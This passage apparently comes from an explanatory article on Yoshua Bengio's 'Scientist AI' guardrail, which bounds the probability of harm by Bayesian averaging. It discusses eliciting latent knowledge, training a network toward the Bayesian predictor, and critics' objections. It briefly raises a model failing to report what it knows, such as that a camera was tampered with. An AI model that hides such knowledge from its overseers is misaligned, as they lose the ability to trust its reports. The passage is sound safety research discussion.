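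Both approaches require a way to determine whether a hypothesis implies harm. Researchers call a general form of this problem "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to report what it has represented internally, for example that someone has tampered with a camera. A posterior over definitions of harm might cover the right one, but if it covers too many, the AI can do nothing. The sceptic considers identifying harm the harder part of the problem and thinks Bayesian averaging contributes little to it.

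Bengio's later work aims to avoid the limit on ensemble size by training one network to output the Bayesian prediction directly. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes a training objective whose global minimum is the Bayesian predictor. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, he argues that such estimates can converge to the true posterior with more computation, without unlimited data. But training may stop short of the global minimum, and the exact posterior is only as good as its prior. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons, and that even a successful version would face the same alignment failures as AI agents.
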